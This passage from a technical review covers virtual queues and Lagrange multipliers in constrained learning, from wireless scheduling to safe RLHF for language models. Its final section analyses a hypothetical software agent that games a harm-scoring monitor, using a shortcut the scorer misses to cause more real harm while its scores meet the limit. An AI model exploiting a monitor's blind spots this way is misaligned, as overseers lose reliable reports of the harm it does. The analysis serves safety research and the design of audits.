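The guarantee requires a safe division to exist in every slot that the scheduler reaches. In the example with two sensors, a channel quality of 0.6 would raise the required shares to 0.33 and 0.83, which add up to more than 1, so no division would be safe. If the ages had been 4 and 1 instead of 5 and 2, both sensors could have gone a whole slot without service. Whether a safe division exists in a bad slot therefore depends on what the scheduler did earlier, but the projection accounts for only one slot ahead. A Lyapunov function over states could show which ages leave enough room for later slots, but calculating one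 requires some knowledge of how the channels will behave. If no safe division exists, Zhang and Mo's scheduler can raise an alarm and minimise the largest excess, and the guarantee lapses until a safe division exists again.

The model also treats service as continuous. A sensor with a 60% share of a slot makes 60% of the progress towards a fresh sample, whereas a real packet either arrives or is lost. If p_i is the probability that a transmission succeeds, the calculated age is only an average, and a real sensor can miss its deadline while the certificate remains at zero. Zhang and Mo state that packet-level safety needs stronger assumptions about the service. They handle errors in carrying out the schedule by adding to each limit a margin at least as large as the error's greatest possible effect on the constraint.

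## Queues against multipliers in simulated wireless networks

A virtual queue takes less computation than the standard Lagrangian method, which must solve a whole learning problem before each update of the multiplier. *AoI-Aware Machine Learning for Constrained Multimodal Sensing-Aided Communications* (2025) adopts a queue for this reason. But the basic queue method optimizes only one step ahead, as the survey *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) points out. A neural network trained with the queue in its reward can account for later steps. *Minimizing the AoI in Resource-Constrained Multi-Source Relaying Systems* (2022) developed such a network, a Lagrangian policy and plain drift-plus-penalty for one scheduling task. Jeong and colleagues make the most direct comparison, because they test queues and multipliers with the same neural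 networks, training algorithm and simulated environment.

### A radio network with 23 budgets

In the standard setting, three base stations serve 20 moving users for 10,000 slots. In each slot, a station is either off or serves one user. Each station has an energy budget that lets it be on in at most 60% of slots. Each user may switch stations at most 149 times, because each switch, called a handover, interrupts service. A handover happens only if a user requests a new station and that station accepts, so the energy and handover budgets depend on each other.

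The score is higher when service is fast, fair and steady. It is the sum of the logarithms of all users' average data rates in a window of 1,000 slots, averaged over the windows. If a station uses up its energy early, users get less service in later windows, which lowers the score sharply. All the scores are negative, and one point corresponds to a difference of about 5% in every user's data rate.

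During training, agents of both families receive the reward

(value of service) − Σ λ_b·(energy used by station b) − Σ λ_u·(handovers of user u)

The form of the penalty is therefore the same, and only the prices λ work differently.

| | Multipliers | Virtual queues |
|---|---|---|
| The price changes | After each training episode | After every slot |
| Price at the start of an episode | The value learned so far | Zero |
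| The agents observe | Remaining budgets, as in *Saute RL* | Queue lengths |
| Usual length of training | 70 episodes | 10 episodes |

The two versions need about the same amount of communication. Each station must broadcast its queue length in every slot in the queue version, while users in the multiplier version observe every station's remaining energy.

The queues and multipliers determine how well the agents spread each budget over the run, but they don't enforce the budgets. Once training is over, a separate rule called action masking switches off any station without enough energy for another slot, and stops users with no handovers left from requesting a new station. This guarantees that every budget holds in every run, whatever the agents have learned. When Jeong and colleagues removed the mask, every learned method broke a budget in at least 96% of runs. The figure is this high partly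 because a run counts as a failure if any of its 23 budgets fails. If the failures were independent, a failure rate of 13% per budget would be enough to produce it.

### Results with the standard budgets

Jeong and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the value of service in the training reward. The table gives the average score for each and, in brackets, the outage, the share of slots in which every station was off.

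| Value of service in training | Multipliers | Queues |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate relative to the user's recent average | −25.8 (7.3%) | −23.0 (9.0%) |
| Data rate relative to the user's average over the whole run | −26.2 (8.8%) | −25.6 (10.4%) |
| Data rate weighted by a queue of missed service | −26.9 (4.6%) | −25.9 (7.6%) |
| Logarithm of the current data rate | −29.2 (14.4%) | −50.7 (27.2%) |

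The queues score slightly better in the first three rows, but none of these differences is statistically significant with five training runs per method. The multipliers have less outage in every row. In the last row, the queues fail because the reward for serving another user is so large that the weight on energy use takes too long to matter. A multiplier adjusts to the size of the reward over many episodes.

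The choice of reward mattered more than the choice between queues and multipliers. Switching from the reward in the third row to the one in the second raised the total data rate by 1.7 to 1.9 Gbps for both queue and multiplier methods, while switching between queues and multipliers changed it by less than 0.15 Gbps in the first three rows. A poor starting value for the running averages lowered one multiplier method's score from −26.2 to −43.4.

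The queues' clearest advantage was shorter training. With the whole-run average as the reward, the queue agents came close to their final performance after a single episode, whereas the energy multipliers took 25 to 30 episodes to settle. Neither family was clearly more stable between training runs. The queues' scores varied less with the best reward (a standard deviation of 0.8, against 2.8 for the multipliers) but more with the other three rewards.

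The two families also used their allowances differently over time. Multiplier agents kept stations on for a steady 53 to 54% of the time, while queue agents began above the allowance and cut back as the weight on the constraint rose. For handovers, the pattern was reversed. Among the third row's methods, queue agents stayed close to the allowance after about 1,000 slots, while multiplier agents exceeded it for the first 8,000.

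Jeong and colleagues also ran plain drift-plus-penalty, which needs no training. It scored −59.0 with 38% outage, because its stations used up their energy early and then stayed off. Trained agents with the same queues and service measure scored −25.9 with 7.6% outage. Learning to plan ahead therefore made far more difference than replacing queues with multipliers.

### The time a queue needs to build up

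The energy multipliers settled at about 40. A station that is always on uses 0.1 watts against an allowance of 0.06, so its queue grows by 0.04 per slot and needs 1,000 slots to reach 40. That is a tenth of a standard run but half of a 2,000-slot run. The measurements fit this estimate fairly well. With the best reward, the queue agents brought their stations' activity to within five percentage points of the allowance after about 1,600 slots in the long runs and 1,160 in the short ones.

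If a station uses up its energy budget before its queue outweighs the gain from being on, the queue never takes effect. Suppose that the station gains G from being on, uses one unit of energy per active slot and may be on for a share η of the time. A one-step controller that weighs the gain against the queue keeps the station on for G/(1 − η) slots before the queue first exceeds G. The energy budget for a run of T slots covers only ηT active slots, so early exhaustion is more likely when the run is shorter or the budget is smaller.

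Multiplying the queue by a constant makes the constraint's weight rise faster. A factor of 8, for example, has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight V for the energy limit from 1 to 1/8. Jeong and colleagues retrained the agents from the first row of the previous table with this factor. The table again gives scores, with outage in brackets.

| Setting | Multipliers | Queue | Queue × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
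| Standard | −25.8 (7.3%) | −23.0 (9.0%) | −21.8 (5.3%) |
| Stations on at most 50% of the time | −24.9 (7.3%) | −28.0 (17.2%) | −22.5 (8.4%) |
| Runs of 2,000 slots | −23.4 (5.4%) | −25.4 (16.4%) | −23.7 (8.3%) |

The unscaled queue did worse than the multipliers in both harder settings, and scaling closed most of the gap or reversed it. In the standard setting, the scaled queue's lead of 4.0 points over the multipliers was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but this was one of many comparisons. A scaling factor of 16 left a little energy unused in that setting. Finding a good factor takes extra training, but trying four factors for ten episodes each would take 40 episodes, compared with 70 for the multipliers.

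In short runs, the multipliers still had the lowest outage, even compared with the scaled queue, because their learned values apply from the first slot. Jeong and colleagues recommend multipliers when runs are short and interruptions do serious harm, and otherwise advise starting with queues.

### What a reset discards

The queues reset to zero at the start of every episode, so each episode begins with the same burst of high cost. Without a mask, this would undo the long-run guarantee of drift-plus-penalty, because the possible excess of Q(T)/T would recur in every episode of T slots instead of shrinking over time. For example, if the queue of the act-or-wait agent with V = 100 were reset every 1,000 steps, its average cost would stay at about 0.35 instead of approaching 0.25.

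In the radio network, the mask turns this early excess into a loss of service at the end of the run. One remedy is to start each queue near the value where it will settle, as Huang and Neely do to reduce delay. Jeong and colleagues did not test this. It might give the queues the multipliers' advantage in short runs, but someone would first have to learn the right starting value, and the multipliers need their extra episodes to do that.

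### A bound for every point within a run

Jeong and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for each family. For multipliers, the average expected violation over K training episodes is at most of order 1/√K, which does not limit how unevenly an agent spends its budget within an episode. For queues, the expected energy use up to any slot t is at most

(allowance up to t) + √(2(ε + C)·t)

where C is a constant that depends on the power of a station, and ε is an upper limit on the average of (queue length) × (energy used beyond the allowance). The proof assumes that such an ε exists. A small ε means that the station rarely overspends while its queue is long.

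The estimated ε from the standard runs was 27.7 for the unscaled queue and 1.6 for the queue multiplied by 8. Halfway through a run, the bound therefore exceeds the allowance by about 18% for the unscaled queue and 5% for the scaled one. Plain drift-plus-penalty had an ε of 463, which makes the bound useless for the first quarter of the run.

This guarantee also applies to an agent that never observes a queue, because the proof uses the queue only to keep count. When Jeong and colleagues later calculated the queues that the multiplier agents would have had, ε was 34.1, close to the value for the unscaled queue. With the lower energy budget, the two values were almost identical, at 58.6 and 58.8. An operator could therefore run a virtual queue alongside a Lagrangian agent just to monitor its energy use.

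### Update speed, visibility and price level

Queue and multiplier methods differ in how often the price changes, where it starts and what the agents observe. Jeong and colleagues change all three at once, so their study cannot fully separate the effects. They vary only the scale of the queue price by itself. Changing that scale removed most of the queues' disadvantage, so their main weakness was a price that stayed too low for too long.

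Faster updates probably explain much of the faster training, because a queue reaches a useful constraint weight within one episode, while a multiplier changes only once per episode. The effect of letting agents see the queues is unknown, because no version hid the queues from the agents or showed them to agents trained with multipliers.

The agents could hardly have learned to spread their budgets over a run without a queue or a multiplier. A run lasts 10,000 slots, but training used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a reward 500 slots away less than 1% of its weight. The mask was also off during training, so the agents never experienced running out of energy. With a higher discount factor and the mask on during training, they might have depended less on either the queue or the multiplier.

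### Rewards that keep queues short

Jeong and colleagues multiply each cost by its current queue. Another approach uses the drift-plus-penalty expression itself as the reward, so that the agent earns

−[L(t+1) − L(t)] − V·(penalty in slot t)

where L is half the sum of the squared queues. Bae and colleagues found a flaw in this reward. If an agent maximises the plain sum of its rewards over an episode, the intermediate values of L cancel, and only L(0) and L(T) remain. The agent could exceed its limit for most of the episode and lose nothing for it, provided that it emptied the queue by the last slot.

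Discounting repairs this. With a discount factor γ below 1, the drift terms add up to

(1 − γ)·[L(1) + γL(2) + γ²L(3) + …] − L(0)

so a long queue costs the agent something in every slot. But the factor 1 − γ makes this cost small. Bae and colleagues used γ = 0.999, which multiplies the weight of the queues by one thousandth.

Bae and colleagues also give a condition under which learning keeps the queues stable. The reward must fall at least in proportion to the total queue length, and must never drop below some fixed minimum. Together these requirements already bound the queue lengths, so most of the theorem's conclusion is contained in its assumptions. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no such minimum, and that with a large V the agent may save power and let the queues grow.

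The test simulated a small computing centre that handles speech recognition, language processing and face recognition for phones, and can pass work on to a larger centre. Incoming work took up about 94% of total capacity. With squared queues in the reward, the trained agent achieved about the same trade-off between power and queue length as plain drift-plus-penalty. With unsquared queues it did better, partly because the test measured average queue length, which this reward targets directly. The agent had a larger advantage when the cost of passing on work rose in jumps, because the numerical solver that plain drift-plus-penalty relied on failed, while the agent still learned a working policy. Training took 6 million steps with unsquared queues and 20 million with squared ones.

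Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Lyapunov Drift-Plus-Penalty Method Tailored for Reinforcement Learning with Queue Stability*, change a sign in the reward:

−[L(t+1) + L(t)] − V·(penalty in slot t)

This amounts to subtracting 2L(t) from the drift reward. A one-step controller would behave as before, since it cannot change the current queue. A learning agent can affect later queues, and now loses reward for every slot in which they are long. Xu and colleagues derive this form by requiring that the reward stay the same if the queue lengths before and after a slot are swapped. That requirement is a design choice, and other rewards would also penalise long queues.

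In long discounted episodes, the new reward ranks policies exactly as the drift reward would if V were divided by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). Xu and colleagues used γ = 0.95, which makes this factor 39. At the same V, their reward gives the queues 39 times as much weight as the drift reward does.

They tested the new reward on ten phones that share a computing server. Compared with two versions of the drift reward at the same values of V, it led to faster learning, shorter queues and lower energy use, though they show the size of these gains only in graphs. Changing the weight alone would normally improve queues only by using more energy, so the new reward may also be easier to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a weighted sum of queue length and energy did about as well, but its results depended more on the choice of weight. The new reward usually gave the steadiest queues, probably because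 squaring penalizes occasional long queues more heavily.

In a routing task with 20 nodes and no energy cost, Xu and colleagues' new method only roughly matched backpressure, the standard queue-based routing rule, and needed far more computation. They did not compare their method with plain drift-plus-penalty when energy had a cost, so their gains are over other learning methods.

### What violations in a simulator can show

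In all these simulations, the cost signal is exact. A station uses a fixed amount of energy per active slot, and a handover either happens or does not. The controller also knows each action's cost in advance and always has a harmless alternative, such as switching a station off, and action masking requires both. A delivery robot could not use masking to prevent collisions on its market route, because it does not know in advance which shift will include one.

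Violations during training in a simulator also do no harm. Jeong and colleagues trained their agents without a mask for 100,000 slots with queues and usually 700,000 with multipliers. If a robot had to learn in a real town, needing a seventh of the practice could make it safer. But Jeong and colleagues do not report how far the agents exceeded their budgets during training, so we cannot tell whether queues or multipliers would do less harm.

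The harms are also small and similar in size. An exhausted energy budget interrupts service for a while, and average outage describes that loss reasonably well. An average would be much less informative about rare accidents. Jeong and colleagues evaluated each method in 25 runs under conditions like those in training. A robot with no serious accident in 25 runs could still have a true accident rate as high as 11% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level.

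## Training language models under safety constraints

Unlike a radio station's energy use, the harmfulness of a piece of text can't be measured with an instrument. Developers who want to limit the harm from a language model therefore train a second model to estimate it, and use the estimate as the cost signal.

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. The most complete answer to a request for help with a crime, for example, is also the most harmful.

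### A reward model, a cost model and a multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two goals. Their annotators labelled each response as harmful or harmless, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model C(x, y), whose score should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The score also stands for a probability. The model's estimate of the chance that an annotator would label the response harmful is

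σ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−C))

so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of −3 means about 5%.

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a score of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they used an average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

The average covers a set of training prompts and the language model's responses to them. The margin d rose from 0 in the first of three training rounds to 3 in the other two, which is a form of tightening. A further penalty, based on a measure of difference called KL divergence, keeps the language model close to its starting version.

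The language model learns to maximise R − λC, and the multiplier changes according to

new ln λ = ln λ + α·λ·J

where J is a moving average of the cost scores plus d. When the steps are small, this rule makes 1/λ fall in proportion to the total excess cost so far. The multiplier is therefore a record of past violations, as a virtual queue is, but it has no floor to limit the credit from good behaviour. In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. If the average cost stayed one point below the limit for 100 updates, λ would fall to about 0.2, and it would take another 100 updates at one point above the limit to bring it back to 1. An ordinary multiplier with the same step size would stop at zero after 25 updates and need only 25 to recover.

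### What a limit on the average score allows

Limiting the average score does not limit the share of harmful responses. If half of a model's responses score −12 and the other half score 5, the average is −3.5, which meets even the stricter limit. But under the cost model, a score of 5 means that a response is almost certainly harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for very safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average cost (*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*). This is error cancellation across responses instead of episodes. They started with a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. When they replaced the cost C with max[C, 0], so that very safe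 responses no longer offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe responses fell.

This stricter cost averages zero only if the model never gives a harmful response. Language models normally assign every possible text a nonzero probability, so they cannot meet that limit exactly, and the multiplier would keep rising throughout training. A milder option would be to limit the average of σ(C), the expected share of harmful responses according to the cost model.

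The cost model also makes mistakes. On test data from all three rounds, the final version agreed with the annotators' safety labels 85.8% of the time and with their harmlessness rankings 70.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make these mistakes worse because it reinforces any response with a low cost score, including harmful ones that the cost model misjudges.

### The results of safe RLHF

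Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with seven billion parameters. According to human annotators, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds. Human judges also found the final model, Beaver-v3, more helpful than the original. These improvements weren't due to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful responses.

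Dai and colleagues made a more informative comparison, with seven fixed multipliers from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This shows that adjusting the multiplier is useful when nobody knows the right value, though a fixed value between those tested might have done as well.

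Later work has kept much of this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier rule for multimodal models, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of limit and one of the released Beaver cost models to train a language model with only 70 million parameters. Some successors change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee.

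### Why the last iterate matters

Developers usually release only the weights from the last iterate, but the basic theory of primal-dual methods covers only a mixture of iterates. Storing such a mixture would take a lot of space for a language model, since a thousand copies of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 14 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The KL penalty removes ties like those in the monitoring task. For any fixed λ, a single policy is best:

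π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp([R(x, y) − λC(x, y)]/β)

where π_ref is the original model and β the weight of the KL penalty. In principle, one frozen model can therefore be optimal for the training prompts. The difficulty is getting training to end there.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an example with one prompt and two responses. The risky response has a reward of 1 and the cautious one 0, and the model may give the risky response at most 30% of the time. The original model does so exactly 30% of the time, which is already optimal. The optimal multiplier λ is 1. The KL penalty is weak (β = 0.05), so small errors in the multiplier change the model's behavior a lot. A model fully trained at λ = 0.9 would give the risky response 76% of the time, and one trained at λ = 1.1 only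 5% of the time. If the multiplier is still oscillating when training stops, the released model could give the risky response far more or far less often than is optimal.

Li and colleagues show that oscillations can even grow. In their simple problem, the policy and the multiplier each move in proportion to the other's distance from the solution. If that proportion is 0.1, the overall distance grows by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps it is 145 times as large.

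### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier, each using a prediction of the other. In each iteration, it takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the trial values. This counteracts the delay that causes the oscillations.

If the algorithm can choose any probabilities for the responses and calculate each step exactly, the distance from the optimal policy and multiplier after t iterations is at most a constant times ρ^t, where ρ < 1. The proof assumes that the Slater condition holds, rewards are bounded, and the original model gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. In the two-response example, the optimistic method converged while the standard one kept oscillating.

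For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the last iterate ends up near the best policy the network can represent. The bound multiplies the error in each step by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 if ρ is 0.99. This error term also depends on p_min. With 32,000 possible tokens (the word fragments that models write in), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so p_min can be at most about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how close a real language model will get to the best policy it can represent.

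Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' first reward and cost models and about 27,000 prompts. In this experiment, they updated the policy in the usual way and used a prediction only for the multiplier. The multiplier moved in the direction 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where the current gradient g_t measures the violation. When these steps are added up, the extra terms cancel except for the first and last, so the multiplier depends on the current violation as well as the accumulated one, much like the controller Stooke and colleagues used to reduce overshoot.

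The optimistic method met the safety limit and earned more reward than the standard method, which ended with worse safety. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that would make the standard method unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original safe RLHF, and the language model's learning rate was about five times as high. The experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates large step sizes, but leaves open whether it beats a well-tuned standard method. Learned reward and cost models scored the responses, so the test could not reveal harmful responses that such models miss.

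### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Safe RLHF trains three models, which takes a lot of memory. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) train only two in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

Their method first uses ordinary DPO to train a model π_r for helpfulness alone. The formula for the best policy above then implies that, for the best policy π at multiplier λ,

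C(x, y) = (β/λ)·ln[π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The less likely the constrained model is to give a response, compared with the purely helpful model, the higher that response's cost. The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the algorithm can train π directly on pairs in which annotators have marked the more harmful response. After each round of training, it samples new responses and raises or lowers λ according to whether people judge them safe.

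Du and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the expected violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, apart from errors due to limited data. This guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all K rounds, not the model from the last round. The designer must know an upper bound related to the Slater condition, and the error terms grow with the number of possible prompts and responses.

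In the experiments, Du and colleagues used two simpler versions. One kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it was not a primal-dual method. The other started from the model trained at λ = 2 and adjusted λ using a released Beaver cost model instead of human feedback. This took less than an hour of extra training and clearly improved the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, both versions did better than every other method tested. On the safety test set from the safe RLHF project, both versions did worse than Beaver-v3.

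| Method | What the theorem covers | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | No theorem | The last model, with an adjustable multiplier |
| Optimistic primal-dual | The last model, up to an error that may be large | The last model, with deliberately large steps |
| Primal-dual DPO | A random draw from all rounds | Models with a fixed multiplier, or one adjusted by a cost model |

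### One queue for each earlier task

No published method appears to use a virtual queue to limit the harm from a language model. Researchers have used queues in model training for other purposes, including to prevent forgetting. When a neural network learns a series of tasks, training on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones.

COLD, the method of Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, stores a few examples from every earlier task k and keeps a queue for that task:

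new Q_k = max[Q_k + (loss on task k now) − (loss of a reference model) − δ, 0]

The model then learns the new task by minimising V times the new task's loss plus the sum over k of Q_k times the loss on task k. The reference is the model from just before the current task. A version called COLD-ORACLE instead uses whichever earlier model did best on task k, which requires storing all the earlier models.

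With the previous model as the reference, adding up the queue updates gives

total increase in loss on task k ≤ Q_k + δ × (number of later tasks)

on the stored examples. The queue length therefore helps to bound the forgetting itself, not just its average. The bound still allows the loss to rise by δ with every new task without lengthening the queue. Shah and colleagues prove the usual trade-off in V, here between learning the current task and keeping the queues short. Both bounds get worse as the tasks become more different from each other.

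In tests on image classifiers, with three data sets and two memory sizes for each, one of COLD's two versions had the highest average accuracy in all six settings, by 0.06 to 2.1 percentage points. But in each setting, at least one competing method forgot less. On CIFAR-100 with the larger memory, for example, COLD had 74.6% accuracy and a forgetting score of 0.05, while a method called CBA had 73.8% and 0.02. The queues thus gave a good compromise, but not the tightest control of the quantity they tracked. With V = 1, forgetting was lowest but accuracy was poor.

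A developer could try the same idea on a language model by treating safety training as an earlier task, so that a queue would grow if later training made the model less safe. Shah and colleagues did not test this.

### A queue that rations updates

In *RCCDA*, a queue limits the average cost of updating a model as its data change. If an update costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per step, the model updates when

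V × (estimated benefit) > Q + 0.4

The exact benefit depends on future data, so the experiments estimate it from the gap between the current loss and its lowest value so far, and from how fast the loss is rising.

The paper proves that the average excess over the budget shrinks to zero if the estimates are perfect. When every update uses the same amount of the budget, the decision rule gives a stronger guarantee that holds however inaccurate the estimates are, as it did for the agent that acts or waits. If the estimated benefit never exceeds G, the queue never exceeds VG + 0.5, so total use exceeds the total budget by at most that amount. Bad estimates lead to badly timed updates, but average use still stays within the budget in the long run.

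In tests on image data that ran for 250 steps and allowed an average of at most one update every ten steps, the method had the highest accuracy in all eight main settings. Its lead over the best alternative was 12.2 percentage points when one data set changed in random spikes (73.0% against 60.8%), but only 0.3 points when the same data set changed in gradual steps. As in the radio network, each cost is known in advance and the controller can always avoid it.

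### A queue during deployment

The multiplier in safe RLHF stops changing after training, and the limit applies only to the mix of prompts used in training. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful response to 0.5% of ordinary prompts and to 10% of adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke harm. If 5% of prompts are adversarial, 0.975% of all responses are harmful, just within a limit of 1%. If 20% are adversarial, 2.4% of all responses are harmful. The frozen model does not adjust to this change because it has no record of its other conversations.

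A virtual queue would detect the change, growing by about 14 per 1,000 responses. To reduce the harm, it would also need some control over the responses, such as switching to a stricter model or putting more weight on the cost score when the system chooses between possible responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* already trades off reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights. A queue could set that trade-off according to recent harm.

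The closest existing method uses a remaining budget instead of a queue. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of Sootla and colleagues to text. Its system, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget and subtracts the cost of the text as the model writes it. A small additional network uses the model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict how possible continuations will turn out. The system then searches for a continuation that does the task well without exhausting the budget.

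Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal solution stays within the budget with probability 1 if a solution with finite cost exists. Their practical system approximates this solution, and reached a safety rate of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-v3. The budget resets with each response, so it would not reflect a rise in harm across many conversations.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its method learns a safe region for the model's internal activations and moves activations that leave the region back into it, similar to the projection in the sensor scheduler. It doesn't need a record of past harm either.

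A queue on harm would depend heavily on the accuracy of its cost signal. Suppose a cost model is wrong about 14.2% of responses, the error rate of Dai and colleagues' final version, and errs equally often on harmful and harmless ones. If 2.4% of responses were harmful, the model would flag about 16%, mostly false alarms. Under a limit of 1%, the queue would keep growing even if the chatbot never gave another harmful response. The operator would have to correct for the error rate or have people check a sample.

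A queue also cannot change what frozen weights are able to produce. It reacts only after someone has received a harmful response, and it treats a catastrophic response like any other harmful response unless the cost signal reflects the difference. Because the queue is outside the model, anyone can run published weights without it, whereas the effects of safe RLHF remain in the weights until someone trains them away.

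## An AI agent in open-ended use: which assumptions fail

A chatbot does its harm through text, whereas an AI agent that can run commands may delete a database or pay the wrong supplier. Suppose a company lets such an agent maintain its software around the clock. The agent fixes bugs, updates servers, answers suppliers' emails and buys computing time. After every step, a separate program scores the harm done, from 0 for none to 1 for an hour of lost work, with higher scores for worse damage. The company accepts an average of 0.001 per step. A virtual queue grows by each score minus 0.001 and never falls below zero, and the agent picks the option that minimises

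Q × (predicted harm) − V × (usefulness)

This agent and its figures are invented, but they make it possible to test the assumptions behind the drift-plus-penalty theorem one at a time.

### What a limit on the average allows

A harm of 1 lengthens the queue by 0.999, and 999 harmless steps then empty it. That is a reasonable way to treat a lost hour of work. But if the agent wipes the company's records and all the backups, a harm scored at 1,000,000, it becomes cautious only after the records are gone. The queue then needs about a billion harmless steps to drain, which takes 32 years at one step per second. Until then, even a tiny predicted harm outweighs almost any usefulness, so the agent does hardly any work. The company would probably reset the queue.

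Over an infinite run, the limit does not require even this much, because any finite amount of harm averages out to zero. An agent could wipe the records once a year for ten years and still meet every limit on the long-run average if it did no harm afterwards.

Capping the score at 1 would keep the queue short, but losing all the records would then count the same as losing an hour. It is better to take disasters out of the average and forbid them with a hard constraint, like the budgets and projections that work within a run. But someone then has to list the disasters in advance and recognise which actions could lead to them.

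### Rare, enormous harms

The theorem bounds the performance loss by B/V, where B is half the average squared difference between a step's harm and its limit. Suppose a quick way of updating servers causes harm of 10⁶ with probability 10⁻⁶ each time. The average squared harm is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶, so B is about 5 × 10⁵. To guarantee a performance loss of at most 0.01, the company must set V to about 5 × 10⁷.

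With such a large V, the queue takes effect far too late. If the quick way is worth 1 more than the careful way and has a predicted harm of 1 (10⁶ × 10⁻⁶), the agent uses it until the queue exceeds V. Each disaster adds a million to the queue, so the agent switches to the careful way only after about fifty disasters.

A much smaller V would be better here. The quick way causes a thousand times the permitted harm on average, so the best policy could use it in at most one step out of a thousand. An agent that never used it would lose only 0.001 per step. The bound B/V does not reflect this small loss, because it depends on the size of the possible harm and not on what the agent would lose by avoiding the quick way.

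The company can do much better by recording expected harm instead of actual harm. Each use of the quick way then adds about 1 to the queue, whether or not anything goes wrong. B falls to 0.5 and the required V falls to 50. The agent stops using the quick way after about fifty uses, and the chance of a disaster during those uses is about 1 in 20,000.

However, someone must now estimate a one-in-a-million risk before the disaster has happened. If they put it at one in a billion, the predicted harm is 0.001, exactly the limit. The agent could then use the quick way at every step and cause a disaster every million steps on average, while the queue stays empty.

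For some kinds of harm, B is infinite. If the probability of a harm larger than x falls as x^(−1.5), for example, the average harm is finite but the average squared harm is not, so no value of V guarantees a finite performance gap. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, allow for such heavy tails when they model the errors of language models that supervise control systems.

### Harm that the score misses

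The queue contains only what the scoring program reports, so the usual bound of c + Q(t)/t, where c is the limit, applies to the average score and not to the true harm. If the scores fall short of the true harm by u on average over the first t steps, adding u to both sides gives

average true harm over the first t steps ≤ c + Q(t)/t + u

The term Q(t)/t shrinks over time if the queue stays short, but u may not shrink. If the program catches only a tenth of all harm, the agent can cause 0.01 units of harm per step, ten times the limit, while its scores average 0.001, so u is 0.009.

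The queue can also make u larger, because it steers the agent towards whatever scores well. Suppose the agent has three ways of doing a job:

| Method | Usefulness | True harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut that the program misses | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without a queue, the agent always uses the quick method and causes 0.01 harm per step. With a queue, it switches to the shortcut whenever Q exceeds 10V. In the long run, it uses the quick method in one step out of ten and the shortcut in the other nine, which brings the average score to exactly 0.001. The true harm averages 0.046 per step, more than four times as much as without the queue. The agent never uses the careful method, because the shortcut has the same score and is more useful.

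If the company knew u, it could tighten the limit from c to c − u. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) considers the opposite error, a learned cost that is too high. Raising the limit by the size of the bias would preserve the safety guarantee, but according to the paper, it is infeasible to estimate the bias in advance. Tightening also fails when u is larger than c, as in both examples.

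Random audits are a better remedy. Suppose people thoroughly check a random 1% of steps after the agent has acted, and add to the queue 100 times any harm that the score missed. The queue then grows by the right amount on average, as long as the auditors are not fooled too. But it becomes much noisier, since finding a single missed harm of 1 adds 100, which takes 100,000 harmless steps to drain. Audits also take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the program misses harm in fewer than one step in a thousand, the auditors must check about 3,000 steps and find no missed harm.

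### Evidence of gamed scores

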